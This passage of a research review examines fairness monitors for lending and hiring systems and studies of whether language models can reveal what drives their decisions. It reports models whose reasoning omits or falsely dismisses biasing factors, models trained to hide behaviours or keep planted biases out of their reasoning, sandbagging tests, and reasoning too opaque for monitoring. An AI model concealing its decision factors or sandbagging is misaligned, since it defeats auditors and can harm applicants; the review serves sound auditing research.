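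Measures such as equalised odds also require the true outcome, which may take years to arrive. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor on COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They replayed records of people screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 as if the predictions were arriving live. A high-risk score can't be counted as a false alarm until the two years have passed. Once the first outcomes were in, less than a month of data was enough to show that false alarms were more common for black defendants than for white ones. Courts would have gone on using the scores during the two-year wait, though Baumeister and colleagues consider it minor for a tool in long-term use. Lenders have a harder problem because they never learn whether the people they refused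 would have repaid.

A monitor can always compute the gap in the decisions so far, but it cannot guarantee anything about future decisions without an assumption about how the system changes, for example that the approval rates are constant. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show this with coin tosses that stand for decisions. One process produces tails forever, and another produces tails up to some unknown moment and heads from then on. Their records are identical until the switch, so no monitor can determine the long-run average from those records.

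### Checking each decision as it is made

A monitor that checks single decisions could warn the lender before it sends a refusal. *Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near, 2022) presents one for neural networks. The monitor estimates whether the prediction would have been different if the person had belonged to another group, and it doesn't require data on the person's actual group.

The method uses two networks. One is the deployed classifier $F$. The developer trains the other, $A$, to predict protected status from the same inputs, which requires group labels at that stage. For each new applicant $x$, the monitor computes how strongly each network's output responds to a small change in each input. These responses form the gradients $\nabla F(x)$ and $\nabla A(x)$. The monitor drops the minus signs, multiplies the two responses for each input, and adds up the products:

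$$PS(x)=|\nabla A(x)|\cdot|\nabla F(x)|$$

An input contributes a lot only if it both carries information about protected status and affects the prediction. In the lender's data with equal finances, changing the postcode from North to South lowers the score by 10 points and raises the probability of belonging to group B from 0.2 to 0.8. If we treat these changes as gradients, postcode's contribution is the product of their sizes, 10 × 0.6 = 6. Finances contribute nothing because they carry no information about group.

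To test the measure, Maughan and colleagues needed to know which predictions were unfair, so they trained a second classifier on data that contained each person twice, once with each value of the protected attribute and with the same outcome both times. They counted an original prediction as unfair if the two classifiers disagreed about that person. They then used the AUC to measure how well prediction sensitivity separated unfair predictions from fair ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfair prediction has a higher sensitivity than a randomly chosen fair one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

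For fully trained networks, the AUC was 66% to 70% on census income data and 75% to 78% on COMPAS data. After a quarter of the training, it was 57% to 60% on the census data but slightly higher on COMPAS than for the fully trained networks. These AUCs are modest for a monitor that flags individual decisions. If the scores of fair and unfair predictions are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 70% means that a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of fair decisions catches about 29% of unfair ones. With 500 unfair decisions among 10,000, the monitor would raise about 147 correct alarms and 950 false ones.

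The figures may also be hard to interpret. Two networks trained separately will disagree about some borderline cases by chance, and a network's output often responds most strongly in those cases. Part of the AUC could therefore reflect closeness to the cut-off rather than sex or race. Comparing the measure with the classifier's plain gradient would settle this. As Maughan and colleagues acknowledge, the second classifier is also an imperfect standard, because copying people's records with only the protected attribute changed leaves proxies such as job category in place.

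The monitor depends on $A$, the learned model of protected status, which captures correlations whatever their cause. If group B has weaker finances, $A$ will learn that income predicts group, and the monitor will give high values to a scorer that uses income and ignores postcode. Maughan and colleagues accept such false alarms. They argue that the measure won't miss real violations as long as $A$ captures the correlations correctly and the gradients are informative. A rule that approves everyone above 60 points has a gradient of zero on either side of the cut-off, so the developer has to monitor the score instead of the decision. $A$ can also go out of date when the applicants change, and such changes are one of the reasons for having a monitor.

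Another weakness is that the monitor raises an alarm only when a value is much higher than the average on test data. For the postcode scorer, the value is 6 for every applicant, strong or weak, so the alarm never sounds. Maughan and colleagues do tell developers to check before launch that the average is low, but the formula doesn't define what counts as low.

The method also requires access to the internals of both networks. A company can run it on its own classifier, but an outside journalist can't, and neither can a lender that rents a language model through an interface that returns only text.

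### Tracking the gap between groups

A stream monitor requires only a log of decisions and group labels, so it works just as well for a rented language model as for a points-based scorer. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool in which the operator writes down a fairness condition and receives a live plot and a warning whenever the condition fails. For the lender, a specification might read:

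```
input approved : Bool
input in_group_a : Bool
trigger abs(approved.prob(given: in_group_a, over: 30d)
          - approved.prob(given: ¬in_group_a, over: 30d)) > 0.1
```

The first two lines declare the data that arrive with each decision. The trigger computes each group's approval rate over the past 30 days and issues a warning if the rates differ by more than 10 percentage points. The postcode penalty produces a gap that large when the groups have equal finances. The code is written in RTLola, an existing language for monitoring systems such as unmanned aircraft. FairMon adds the `prob` operator, which shortened one half of the equalised-odds specification for COMPAS from 30 lines to 13.

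A monitor can detect a new gap much sooner if it averages over only recent decisions. Suppose the lender has decided 10,000 applications from each group with no gap when an update introduces an 18-point gap. If the monitor averages over the whole history, the measured gap will reach the 10-point threshold after another 12,500 decisions per group. With a window of the latest 500 decisions per group, it would reach the threshold after about 280. The shorter window makes the estimate noisier, with a standard error of about 3 points at 500 decisions per group.

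Noise is worst at the start. If the lender approves the first two applicants from group A and refuses the first two from group B, the measured gap is 100 points. In their 2025 paper, Baumeister and colleagues dampen such swings by mixing a prior guess $\gamma$ into each rate, with a weight of $\kappa$ imaginary decisions:

$$\text{estimated rate}=\frac{\text{approvals}+\gamma\kappa}{\text{decisions}+\kappa}$$

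With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\kappa=24$, the 100-point gap shrinks to 7.7 points. One simulation used these values for a company that hired 50% of men and 20% of women. The monitor, with a threshold of 10 points, raised alarms constantly from about the 85th time step. It raised none for a simulated company that hired half of each group.

The smoothing does not guarantee a maximum probability of a false alarm, so operators have to tune it by simulation. In simulated university admissions with a 10-point threshold, random selection triggered 187 times as many alarms as a method that equalised acceptance rates when the weight was 80, but only about six times as many when it was 30.

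An approval rate also depends on where the cut-off lies. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, therefore compare the scores themselves. Their monitor sorts each group's scores and divides them into bins of equal size, such as the lowest tenth, the next tenth and so on. For each bin $b$, it subtracts one group's average from the other's:

$$QDD_b=\bar{s}_{1,b}-\bar{s}_{2,b}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{1,b}$ and $\bar{s}_{2,b}$ are the two groups' average scores in bin $b$, and QDD stands for quantile demographic disparity. With one bin, QDD is the difference between the group averages. With as many bins as people, it compares individuals with the same rank in their own groups. QDD can be computed without true outcomes, and the result is in the units of the score, such as dollars.

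Ghosh and colleagues tried it on a made-up model that predicted starting salaries for 20,000 artificial job seekers a day. On the second day they simulated a bug that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as a graduate, which lowered her predicted salary by $20,000. The measure, with one bin, went from $156 to −$8,677 and recovered on the third day when the bug was gone. (The size of the drop is odd. They state that 20% of applicants had postgraduate degrees, which implies an average loss of about $4,000 for women.)

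They also checked whether approval-rate measures would have caught the bug, using salary cut-offs of $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. The four-fifths rule caught it only at $200,000, and an alarm set at a 20-point gap never did. These misses were mostly due to lenient thresholds. At the $100,000 cut-off, the gap in approval rates went from 0.9 points in women's favour to 8.3 points against them. With about 10,000 men and 10,000 women a day, a shift of that size is far beyond chance, so a monitor that tested for a change would have raised an alarm.

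None of these stream monitors can show why a gap exists. Of the lender's scorers, the one that ignores postcode would trigger the strongest alarm, because group B's finances are weaker in that case. FairCanary also compares the two groups' average feature attributions. On the day of the bug, it assigned most of the gap to education, which would help a developer find the fault. But the same output could appear if women really had fewer postgraduate degrees, so somebody still has to inspect the records.

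The FairMon paper has a real example of an unexplained gap. Baumeister and colleagues used the tool on the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions in December 2025. Large platforms must report such decisions to an EU database. The share of automated decisions stayed above 90% for Italian and English content, but for German it often fell below 80% and then rose to nearly 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest that the store may lack moderators who are fluent in some languages. The weekend pattern fits a staffing explanation, but the data contain no staffing records to confirm it.

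### How long a monitor has to wait

A small gap takes many decisions to detect. Suppose the lender approves 50% of group A and 45% of group B and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a single test at the 5% level. The standard formula for the number of decisions needed from each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.4975}{0.0025}\approx1{,}560$$

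The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A lender that decides 100 applications a day, half from each group, would need 31 days to collect enough decisions. If group B makes up only a tenth of applicants, it would need about 86 days. Detecting the 18-point gap from the postcode penalty takes only about 106 decisions per group.

This calculation assumes that the lender tests once, on a date fixed in advance. A monitor tests repeatedly, and each test can produce a false alarm. If there is no gap and the monitor runs an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%. At a hundred points it is about 37%, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

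Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees. With a pointwise guarantee, the monitor's interval at any one moment has, for example, a 95% probability of containing the true value. With a uniform guarantee, there is a 95% probability that every interval the monitor ever produces contains it. They prove that if the monitor runs forever, the standard pointwise interval for a fair coin will, with probability 1, be wrong at some time.

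Uniform intervals have to be wider. Cano and colleagues give simple formulas for both, for a rate that doesn't change. After $t$ decisions, with error probability $\delta$, the pointwise and uniform margins are

$$\varepsilon^p_t=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2t}},\qquad \varepsilon^u_t=\sqrt{\frac{1.1\,\big(2\log(\pi\log t/\sqrt6)+\log(2/\delta)\big)}{t}}$$

After 1,560 decisions about one group, at 95% confidence, the pointwise margin, which is valid for a single check, is ±3.4 points, and the uniform margin, which stays valid under repeated checking, is ±7.6 points. The uniform margin takes about 8,000 decisions to shrink to ±3.4. Part of its extra width comes from the loose constant in its formula (1.1, where the pointwise formula has 0.5) and not from repeated checking.

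A sequential test is usually a better choice if the lender only wants to know whether a gap exists. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) treats the test as a game in which a gambler bets against the claim that the groups have equal approval rates. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Each round uses one new decision from each group, with $a_t$ and $b_t$ equal to 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Before the round, the gambler chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ between −1 and 1, and the money then changes to

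$$K_t=K_{t-1}\,\big(1+\lambda_t(a_t-b_t)\big)$$

If the approval rates are equal, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The monitor can therefore check after every decision, raise an alarm at 20 units, and keep its false-alarm probability at or below 5%. If the rates differ, a gambler who learns from earlier rounds will eventually reach 20 units.

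For approval rates of 50% and 45%, the best stake is 0.1. The money grows by 10% when the lender approves the applicant from group A and refuses the one from group B, shrinks by 10% when the reverse happens, and otherwise stays the same. It reaches 20 units after about 1,200 pairs on average. For the approval rates of 74% and 56% under the postcode penalty, the best stake is about 0.38, and the money reaches 20 units after about 85 pairs on average. A real monitor takes longer because it has to learn the stake and allow for a gap in either direction. But it can stop early when the gap is large, and the lender doesn't have to guess the size of the gap in advance.

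A test of exact equality will eventually raise an alarm even over a gap of a tenth of a point, so the operator should choose a tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) builds one into its tests, which are designed for an auditor who submits cases from a fixed pool and wants to use as few as possible. If the auditor can obtain scores as well as decisions, the paper also tests for gaps in the scores, but it treats these tests as proxies for the test on decisions. A gap in scores need not produce a gap in decisions. In the lender's data, the penalty lowers group B's average score by 6 points relative to group A's when finances are equal, whatever the cut-off. If the cut-off were so low that everyone got a loan, the score gap would remain but the approval gap would be zero.

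The formulas so far also assume that decisions are independent of one another. Cano and colleagues describe a process that flips one of two coins and rarely switches between them. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Heads and tails balance out over time, but a monitor that assumes independence would report a bias with high confidence after many flips of the same coin. Loan decisions could behave this way if, for instance, a marketing campaign brought in similar applicants for weeks.

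Henzinger and colleagues handle such dependence by modelling the system and its applicants as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities depending only on the current state. The monitor works well if it can observe every state. In their tests, updates took between 13 and 54 microseconds, and the intervals centred on the true values. If some states are hidden, such as an applicant's credit score, the monitor must allow for the chain's mixing time, the number of steps the chain needs to settle into its long-run behaviour. The margin for a simple average then includes a factor of $\sqrt{9\tau}$, where $\tau$ is an upper bound on the mixing time.

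In the lending example, with 171 hidden states, the bound was about 170,590 steps. Narrowing the error on the demographic parity gap from 1 to 0.1 would take about $10^{12}$ observations, or over 30,000 years at one per second. After about 700 million steps, the monitor's best estimate had nearly converged, but its interval still covered every possible value. Much of this is because the bound is loose. In a smaller example, the general method gave a bound of 205 steps, while a sharper analysis gave 7.45. Even so, a guarantee that covers unknown dependence can be too weak for any real lender to use. The model also assumes that the transition probabilities never change, which retraining would violate.

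### When nobody recorded the group

All the stream monitors need to know each applicant's group, and many operators don't. A common substitute is to infer it. In the United States, lenders and regulators have used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. For group $g$, surname $s$ and area $z$,

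$$P(g\mid s,z)\propto P(g\mid s)\,P(z\mid g)$$

Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and the rest to group B. One of them applies from South, where 20% of group A and 80% of group B live. The odds that this applicant belongs to group A are 7/3 × 1/4, or about 0.58 to 1, a probability of 37%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. First names can also help predict sex and age, but names and addresses reveal little about disability.

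Suppose two groups are the same size and 20% of the people in each are assigned to the wrong one. If these mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the measured gap is 60% of the true gap. A 5-point gap is then measured as 3 points, and the single test needs about 4,340 decisions per group instead of 1,560.

Mistakes in guessing an applicant's group are often related to the decisions, though, because the address used to guess the group may also affect the decision. The table shows what happens if the lender infers group from postcode alone. One method assigns everyone in North to group A and everyone in South to group B. The other counts each applicant from North as 80% A and 20% B, and the reverse for South.

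| Scorer and applicants | True gap | Gap from assigned groups | Gap from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode penalty, equal finances | 18 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| Postcode penalty, B stronger | 0 points | 16 points | 9.6 points |
| No penalty, B weaker | 30 points | 18 points | 10.8 points |

Inference can exaggerate a gap, invent one or hide most of it. Using probabilities gives the right answer in the first row because the decisions there differ between groups only through postcode. The lender can't determine which row it is in from the inferred data, so it would have to collect true labels for at least a sample of applicants.

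Regulation B generally forbids US lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It makes exceptions for mortgages on an applicant's main home, where lenders must ask for some of this information, and for self-tests that a lender designs to check its compliance. A credit card company that wants to monitor racial gaps will therefore usually have to infer race or set up such a test.

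In the European Union, data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so an operator can monitor gaps between men and women under the ordinary rules. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment tools. They may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

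This permission is poorly suited to continuous monitoring. Ghosh and colleagues cited the European Commission's earlier draft, which covered "bias monitoring, detection and correction". The adopted paragraph leaves out monitoring and refers to the rules on training, validation and testing data, so it is uncertain whether a provider may keep collecting applicants' ethnicity as long as the system runs. The permission also covers only providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name. A bank that buys its scorer from another company is a deployer, so the permission does not cover it, although the bank holds the live decisions.

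In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the paragraph with a new Article 4a, which would extend the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. Under that proposal, the bank could process the data itself, subject to similar safeguards. An operator should check which version is in force before it collects the data.

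## Can a model say which factors moved its decision?

A monitor can show that two groups get different decisions without showing why. A language model seems to offer an easier way to find out, because it produces text about its decisions. This text includes the chain of thought it generates in every case and any self-report it generates when prompted. The two need separate tests, because a model's chain of thought can leave out a factor that its self-report would include.

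### Searching for factors that the reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning can leave out a factor that changed its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models shifted towards A on new questions and wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. On questions about social stereotypes, they also justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotypes.

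Turpin and colleagues knew which factor to look for because they had planted it. An auditor of a loan model usually doesn't, so Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search. Their pipeline needs only a set of applications and the ability to query the model. It works as follows:

1. Software sorts the applications into 10 clusters of similar texts and picks three from each. A second language model reads these 30 and proposes concepts that might affect the decision, such as religion or formal writing. It doesn't see any of the tested model's decisions. For each concept it writes instructions for adding it to an application, removing it, and recognising it in a piece of reasoning.
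2. The pipeline collects the tested model's reasoning on unedited applications and drops any concept that more than 30% of the responses cite as a reason. Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it.
3. For each remaining concept, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that promotes the concept and one that removes it. A judge model screens out concepts whose edits also change something else. This screening removed 42% of the candidates.
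4. The tested model decides on both versions, and McNemar's test checks whether the flips favour one side.
5. Another model reads the reasoning in the pairs that flipped and checks whether it cites the concept.

A concept that passes the whole sequence counts as an unverbalized bias. If $D$ is the set of flipped pairs, and $V(x)=1$ when the reasoning for either version of application $x$ cites the concept, the last step requires

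$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}V(x)\le 0.3$$

Testing many concepts produces false alarms, so the pipeline divides the 5% error rate by the number of concepts it tests. With 50 concepts, each one must reach a significance level of 0.1%. To save money, the pipeline begins with 20 applications per cluster and doubles the number at each stage. It stops testing a concept early if the evidence for it is overwhelming or a significant result has become very unlikely. These rules cut the cost by about a third.

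Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models from 2025: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives some of the larger unverbalized effects in each of the three tasks.

| Task | Applications | Effect on the rate of favourable decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews for a software job | 1,336 | Claude Sonnet 4: women +5.1 points; QwQ-32B: Black candidates +5.1, Spanish speakers +4.0 |
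| Loans | 2,500 | Claude Sonnet 4: ethnic minorities +6.0; Gemma 3 27B: proficient English +4.8, formal tone +4.4 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | QwQ-32B: women +6.0; Gemma 3 27B: perceived racial minorities +5.1 |

Every unverbalized effect of gender favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The hiring results agree with those of Karvonen and Marks, who had tested for race and sex by hand on the same résumés and also found no mention of either factor in the reasoning. The language effects are new. They matter to a lender because an applicant's command of English correlates with national origin, a protected characteristic under US credit law.

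### Reading the citation rate

In the religion test on Claude Sonnet 4, where the effect was 3.7 points, the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs. By the standard formula for McNemar's test, the published p-value implies about 350 flipped pairs, so the reasoning cited religion in about 43 of them. The rate is hard to interpret because the flips went in both directions. Only the minority-religion version got the loan in roughly 220 pairs, and only the other version did in roughly 130.

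Some of these decisions probably flipped for unrelated reasons, such as random variation between two runs of the model, and in those cases religion was correctly omitted from the reasoning. If all 130 flips against the trend were of this kind, along with 130 in the other direction, then religion caused only the remaining 90 or so, and the reasoning cited it in at most 43 of those. On these figures, the reasoning omitted religion in at least half of the decisions that religion changed, though the share could be lower than 12.4% suggests. Each version got only one response, so the flips alone don't show how many were due to chance. Resubmitting unchanged applications would help to estimate that number.

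The search also showed that models cite many factors in their reasoning. In the loan task, the citation filters removed about 97% of the concepts proposed for QwQ-32B. In the hiring task, they removed many concepts with significant effects, such as how near a candidate lived and whether the candidate had international experience, because the models discussed them openly. An auditor who reads the reasoning will learn about most of the factors that matter, but the missing ones may be those the law prohibits.

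A model may still be using a concept that the pipeline removes from the list. For the other six models, the pipeline filtered out religion in the loan task because their reasoning cited it, but a lender can break the law by using a factor even if its model's reasoning cites it openly. The filter also counts a factor as cited when the reasoning mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok's reasoning on loans described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail affects the decision anyway, that statement is false and would mislead a reader more than leaving the detail out, yet the pipeline wouldn't list it as an unverbalized bias. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their filter removes too much for Grok, whose reasoning mentions demographic details far more than that of the other models. Grok's reasoning mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5%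 of responses to unedited applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

The researchers tested the pipeline on biases they had planted. In 80 trials, they instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour one of 20 concepts, and in half of the trials they also told it to keep the bias out of its reasoning. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 secret biases, always with the right direction, and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the citation checker mistook ordinary financial language for a mention of the concept. The checker agreed with labels from two human readers 84% of the time. Its errors were mostly detections of citations that weren't there, so they tend to leave unverbalized biases off the pipeline's list.

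The larger gap is in the first step, where the second language model proposes the concepts to test. If it doesn't propose a factor, the pipeline can't test that factor unless a person thinks to add it by hand.

### Biased reasoning and biased answers

Reasoning can also be biased, and an auditor might hope that biased reasoning goes with biased decisions. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five open models with BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 questions about 11 kinds of social bias. In the paper's example of the format, people from two races visit a restaurant, the restaurant blows up, and the model has to say who did it. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled each piece of reasoning as biased or not, and the researchers compared six ways to detect biased reasoning that need less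 compute.

The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was usually below 0.6. At 0.6, one quantity accounts for 36% of the variation in the other, so an auditor who flagged decisions by their reasoning would miss many biased ones and flag many sound ones. The true correlation may be stronger, because errors in the labels lower the measured one. If the labels had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.72 would be measured as 0.6. The questions also concern stereotypes about strangers, which is a different task from deciding on a loan application.

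Rajwal and colleagues also inserted reasoning into the prompt. Unbiased reasoning reduced bias in the answers of all five models, and biased reasoning increased it. The reasoning a model writes can therefore influence its answer, even though that reasoning leaves out other influences.

Written reasoning is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps. Approving a loan from a short form probably isn't that hard. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Auditors therefore shouldn't assume that newer models have the same citation rates as 2025 models.

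### Asking the model for its weights

Alternatively, a lender could give the model a list of inputs and ask it to report the weight it gave each one, from −100 to +100. To check these answers, a researcher needs to know the real weights and rule out that the answers are based only on common sense. For example, a model that reports a preference for larger flats may only be repeating the preference most people have.

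Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one type of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. For each character they drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, so that Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. With $\omega_i$ as the weight on attribute $i$ and $o_i$ as an option's normalised value on that attribute, the character picks the option with the higher total:

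$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

They then fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, by training them further on 50 choices by each character. None of these examples included the weights.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers had each model make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained them. These learned weights correlated with the random targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also asked the models how heavily each attribute counted, using separate conversations so that the models couldn't look back at their own choices. They averaged ten answers per character.

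The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights, using the correct weights for half the characters as examples, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best figure for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

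The last experiment matters more to a lender because a rented model's reliance on a prohibited factor usually comes from its general training, not from a researcher's random numbers. The researchers introduced 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained into the models. To choose a cereal for one of them, Jean Valjean, a model could draw only on preferences it already had. The models' reports correlated with these preferences at 0.46 and 0.40 before the training in reporting, and at 0.71 and 0.70 after it.

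Without random weights, this experiment can't rule out guessing. Common sense shapes a model's native choices and could also shape its reports, so the two would agree even if the reports had no connection to the process behind the choices. A useful control would be to ask a different model to guess the weights. If its guesses were as accurate as the self-reports, the self-reports would have added no information.

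Even the experiment with random weights doesn't establish how the models come to report their weights, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models examine their own workings. Fine-tuning on choices may have separately trained the models to choose by certain weights and to state those weights. If so, a later change could alter a model's choices without altering its reports, so the distinction could matter even to an auditor who only wants the correct weights.

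### How an accurate report can miss a small weight

A correlation of 0.75 mostly reflects whether the large weights are in roughly the right order. Suppose the invented lender replaces its scorer with a language model, measures the weights behind the model's decisions, and asks the model to report those weights.

| Factor | Actual weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 70 |
| Debts | −60 | −50 |
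| Payment history | 50 | 60 |
| Savings | 30 | 30 |
| South postcode | −10 | 0 |

The correlation between the columns is 0.99, far higher than any Plunkett and colleagues observed, but the report incorrectly rules out the one weight the lender needed to find. Even a small weight can do a lot of harm. In the original scorer, a 10-point penalty changed the outcome for every middling applicant who lived in South.

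At the accuracy that real models reach, even a moderate weight can disappear. Random weights between −100 and +100 have a standard deviation of 57.7. If reports correlate with the true weights at $r$, and the relationship is linear, the typical error in estimating a weight from a report is

$$57.7\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

This gives 49 points for $r=0.54$ and 38 points for $r=0.75$. A reported weight of zero would be compatible with a true weight of 20 or 30 in either direction. (Some of this error may belong to the measured weights, since the researchers estimated five of them from only 50 choices.)

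The paper's examples also differ from prohibited factors. They involve condos, refrigerators, loans and holidays, with attributes such as natural light and quiet surroundings, and Plunkett and colleagues give no separate result for a protected attribute. Models' reports about race may well be less accurate than their reports about ceiling height, because developers train models to avoid discriminatory statements, which may also teach them to deny that race affected a decision, whether or not it did. Such errors would all understate the effect of race, so averaging ten answers wouldn't remove them.

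A direct test would use the same design. A researcher would fine-tune versions of a model on lending decisions that give religion a random weight, positive in some versions and negative in others, and then compare each version's reported weight with its learned one. Until someone runs this test with weights as small as those in the loan results, the correlations are weak evidence of whether a lender can rely on a model's denial that it used religion.

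### Training models to describe what they learned

Asking a model how much weight it gave each factor works only for factors already on the list. Other researchers train the model to answer open questions, such as whether it has any unusual habits.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune hundreds of copies of one base model (Llama 3.3 70B in most experiments), each with a known behaviour. One copy always chooses the cheapest home, and another plays down fire risks. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any copy with the adapter attached describes its own behaviour. A second round of training rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones. The auditor attaches the adapter to a new version of the same base model and asks what that version does.

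The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and were trained not to disclose them. An automated investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

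Wrong descriptions were also common. The adapter tends to make a model describe behaviours from the adapter's training even when the model lacks them. In a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, 33% of responses from two models that did sandbag mentioned something like it, but so did 15.8% of responses from similar models that didn't. One such response therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. It would raise an auditor's estimate from 10% to about 19%.

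The adapters work best on behaviours that fine-tuning has added to the base model. For two AuditBench behaviours, 22% and 26% of responses correctly described the behaviour when fine-tuning had added it, but only 8% and 10% did when the base model already had it. If a lender's rented language model tends to favour or reject certain applicants, that tendency will often have been in the base model already.

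*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) trains a separate adapter for each model under audit. The method requires access to the model's internals and its fine-tuning data. It records the model's activations on that data and on ordinary prompts, and takes the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents the learned behaviour. It trains the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. A further training term keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English, since otherwise a model that had learned to switch into French might start writing French instead of describing the switch.

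On eight versions of the model Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without, this method had an average hit rate of 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. The hit rate is lenient because it counts a question as a success if any one of five answers describes the target. The new method named a wrong behaviour in 29% of all its answers, and the introspection adapter did so in 59%. When independent raters checked the automated labels, the improvement shrank from a factor of about two to between 1.3 and 1.7.

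The introspection adapter was also inconsistent. It scored 1.00 on a model that inserted French phrases into English replies and 0.00 on one that switched to French altogether. Nearly every answer about the second model confidently described some other behaviour. An auditor who didn't already know how the models behaved could not have told the two cases apart by the tone of the answers.

An experiment by Kutsyk and Zieliński bears directly on small biases. They followed a model as it learned to reply in French whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. They scored the learning from 0 (no effect of the marker) to 1 (French always and only with the marker), and trained a new adapter at each stage. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the score was 0.26 or less, and above 0.50 once the score reached 0.70. This is good evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned and don't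 merely repeat its training data, which was the same throughout. It also suggests that reports appear only when a behaviour is strong. A 3.7-point shift in loan approvals is very weak by comparison, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

Neither paper tests a model that uses a protected attribute to make decisions about people. Their success rates are for finding conspicuous habits, and nobody yet knows how well those rates would hold for a slight preference among loan applicants.

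### Translating activations into text

Another approach doesn't ask the model anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short text, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the text and $R(z)$ the rebuilt version, training minimises the average of

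$$\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

The reasoning is that if the activation can be recovered from a text, the text must contain much of the activation's information. The finished tools accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then limiting how far the text-writing copy can drift.

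These texts can reveal details such as a user's gender or occupation when the context allows a model to infer them. One case comes close to reliance on a protected attribute, because the model inferred a trait that the user hadn't stated and the inference changed its output. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker, based on slight and misleading cues. That led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

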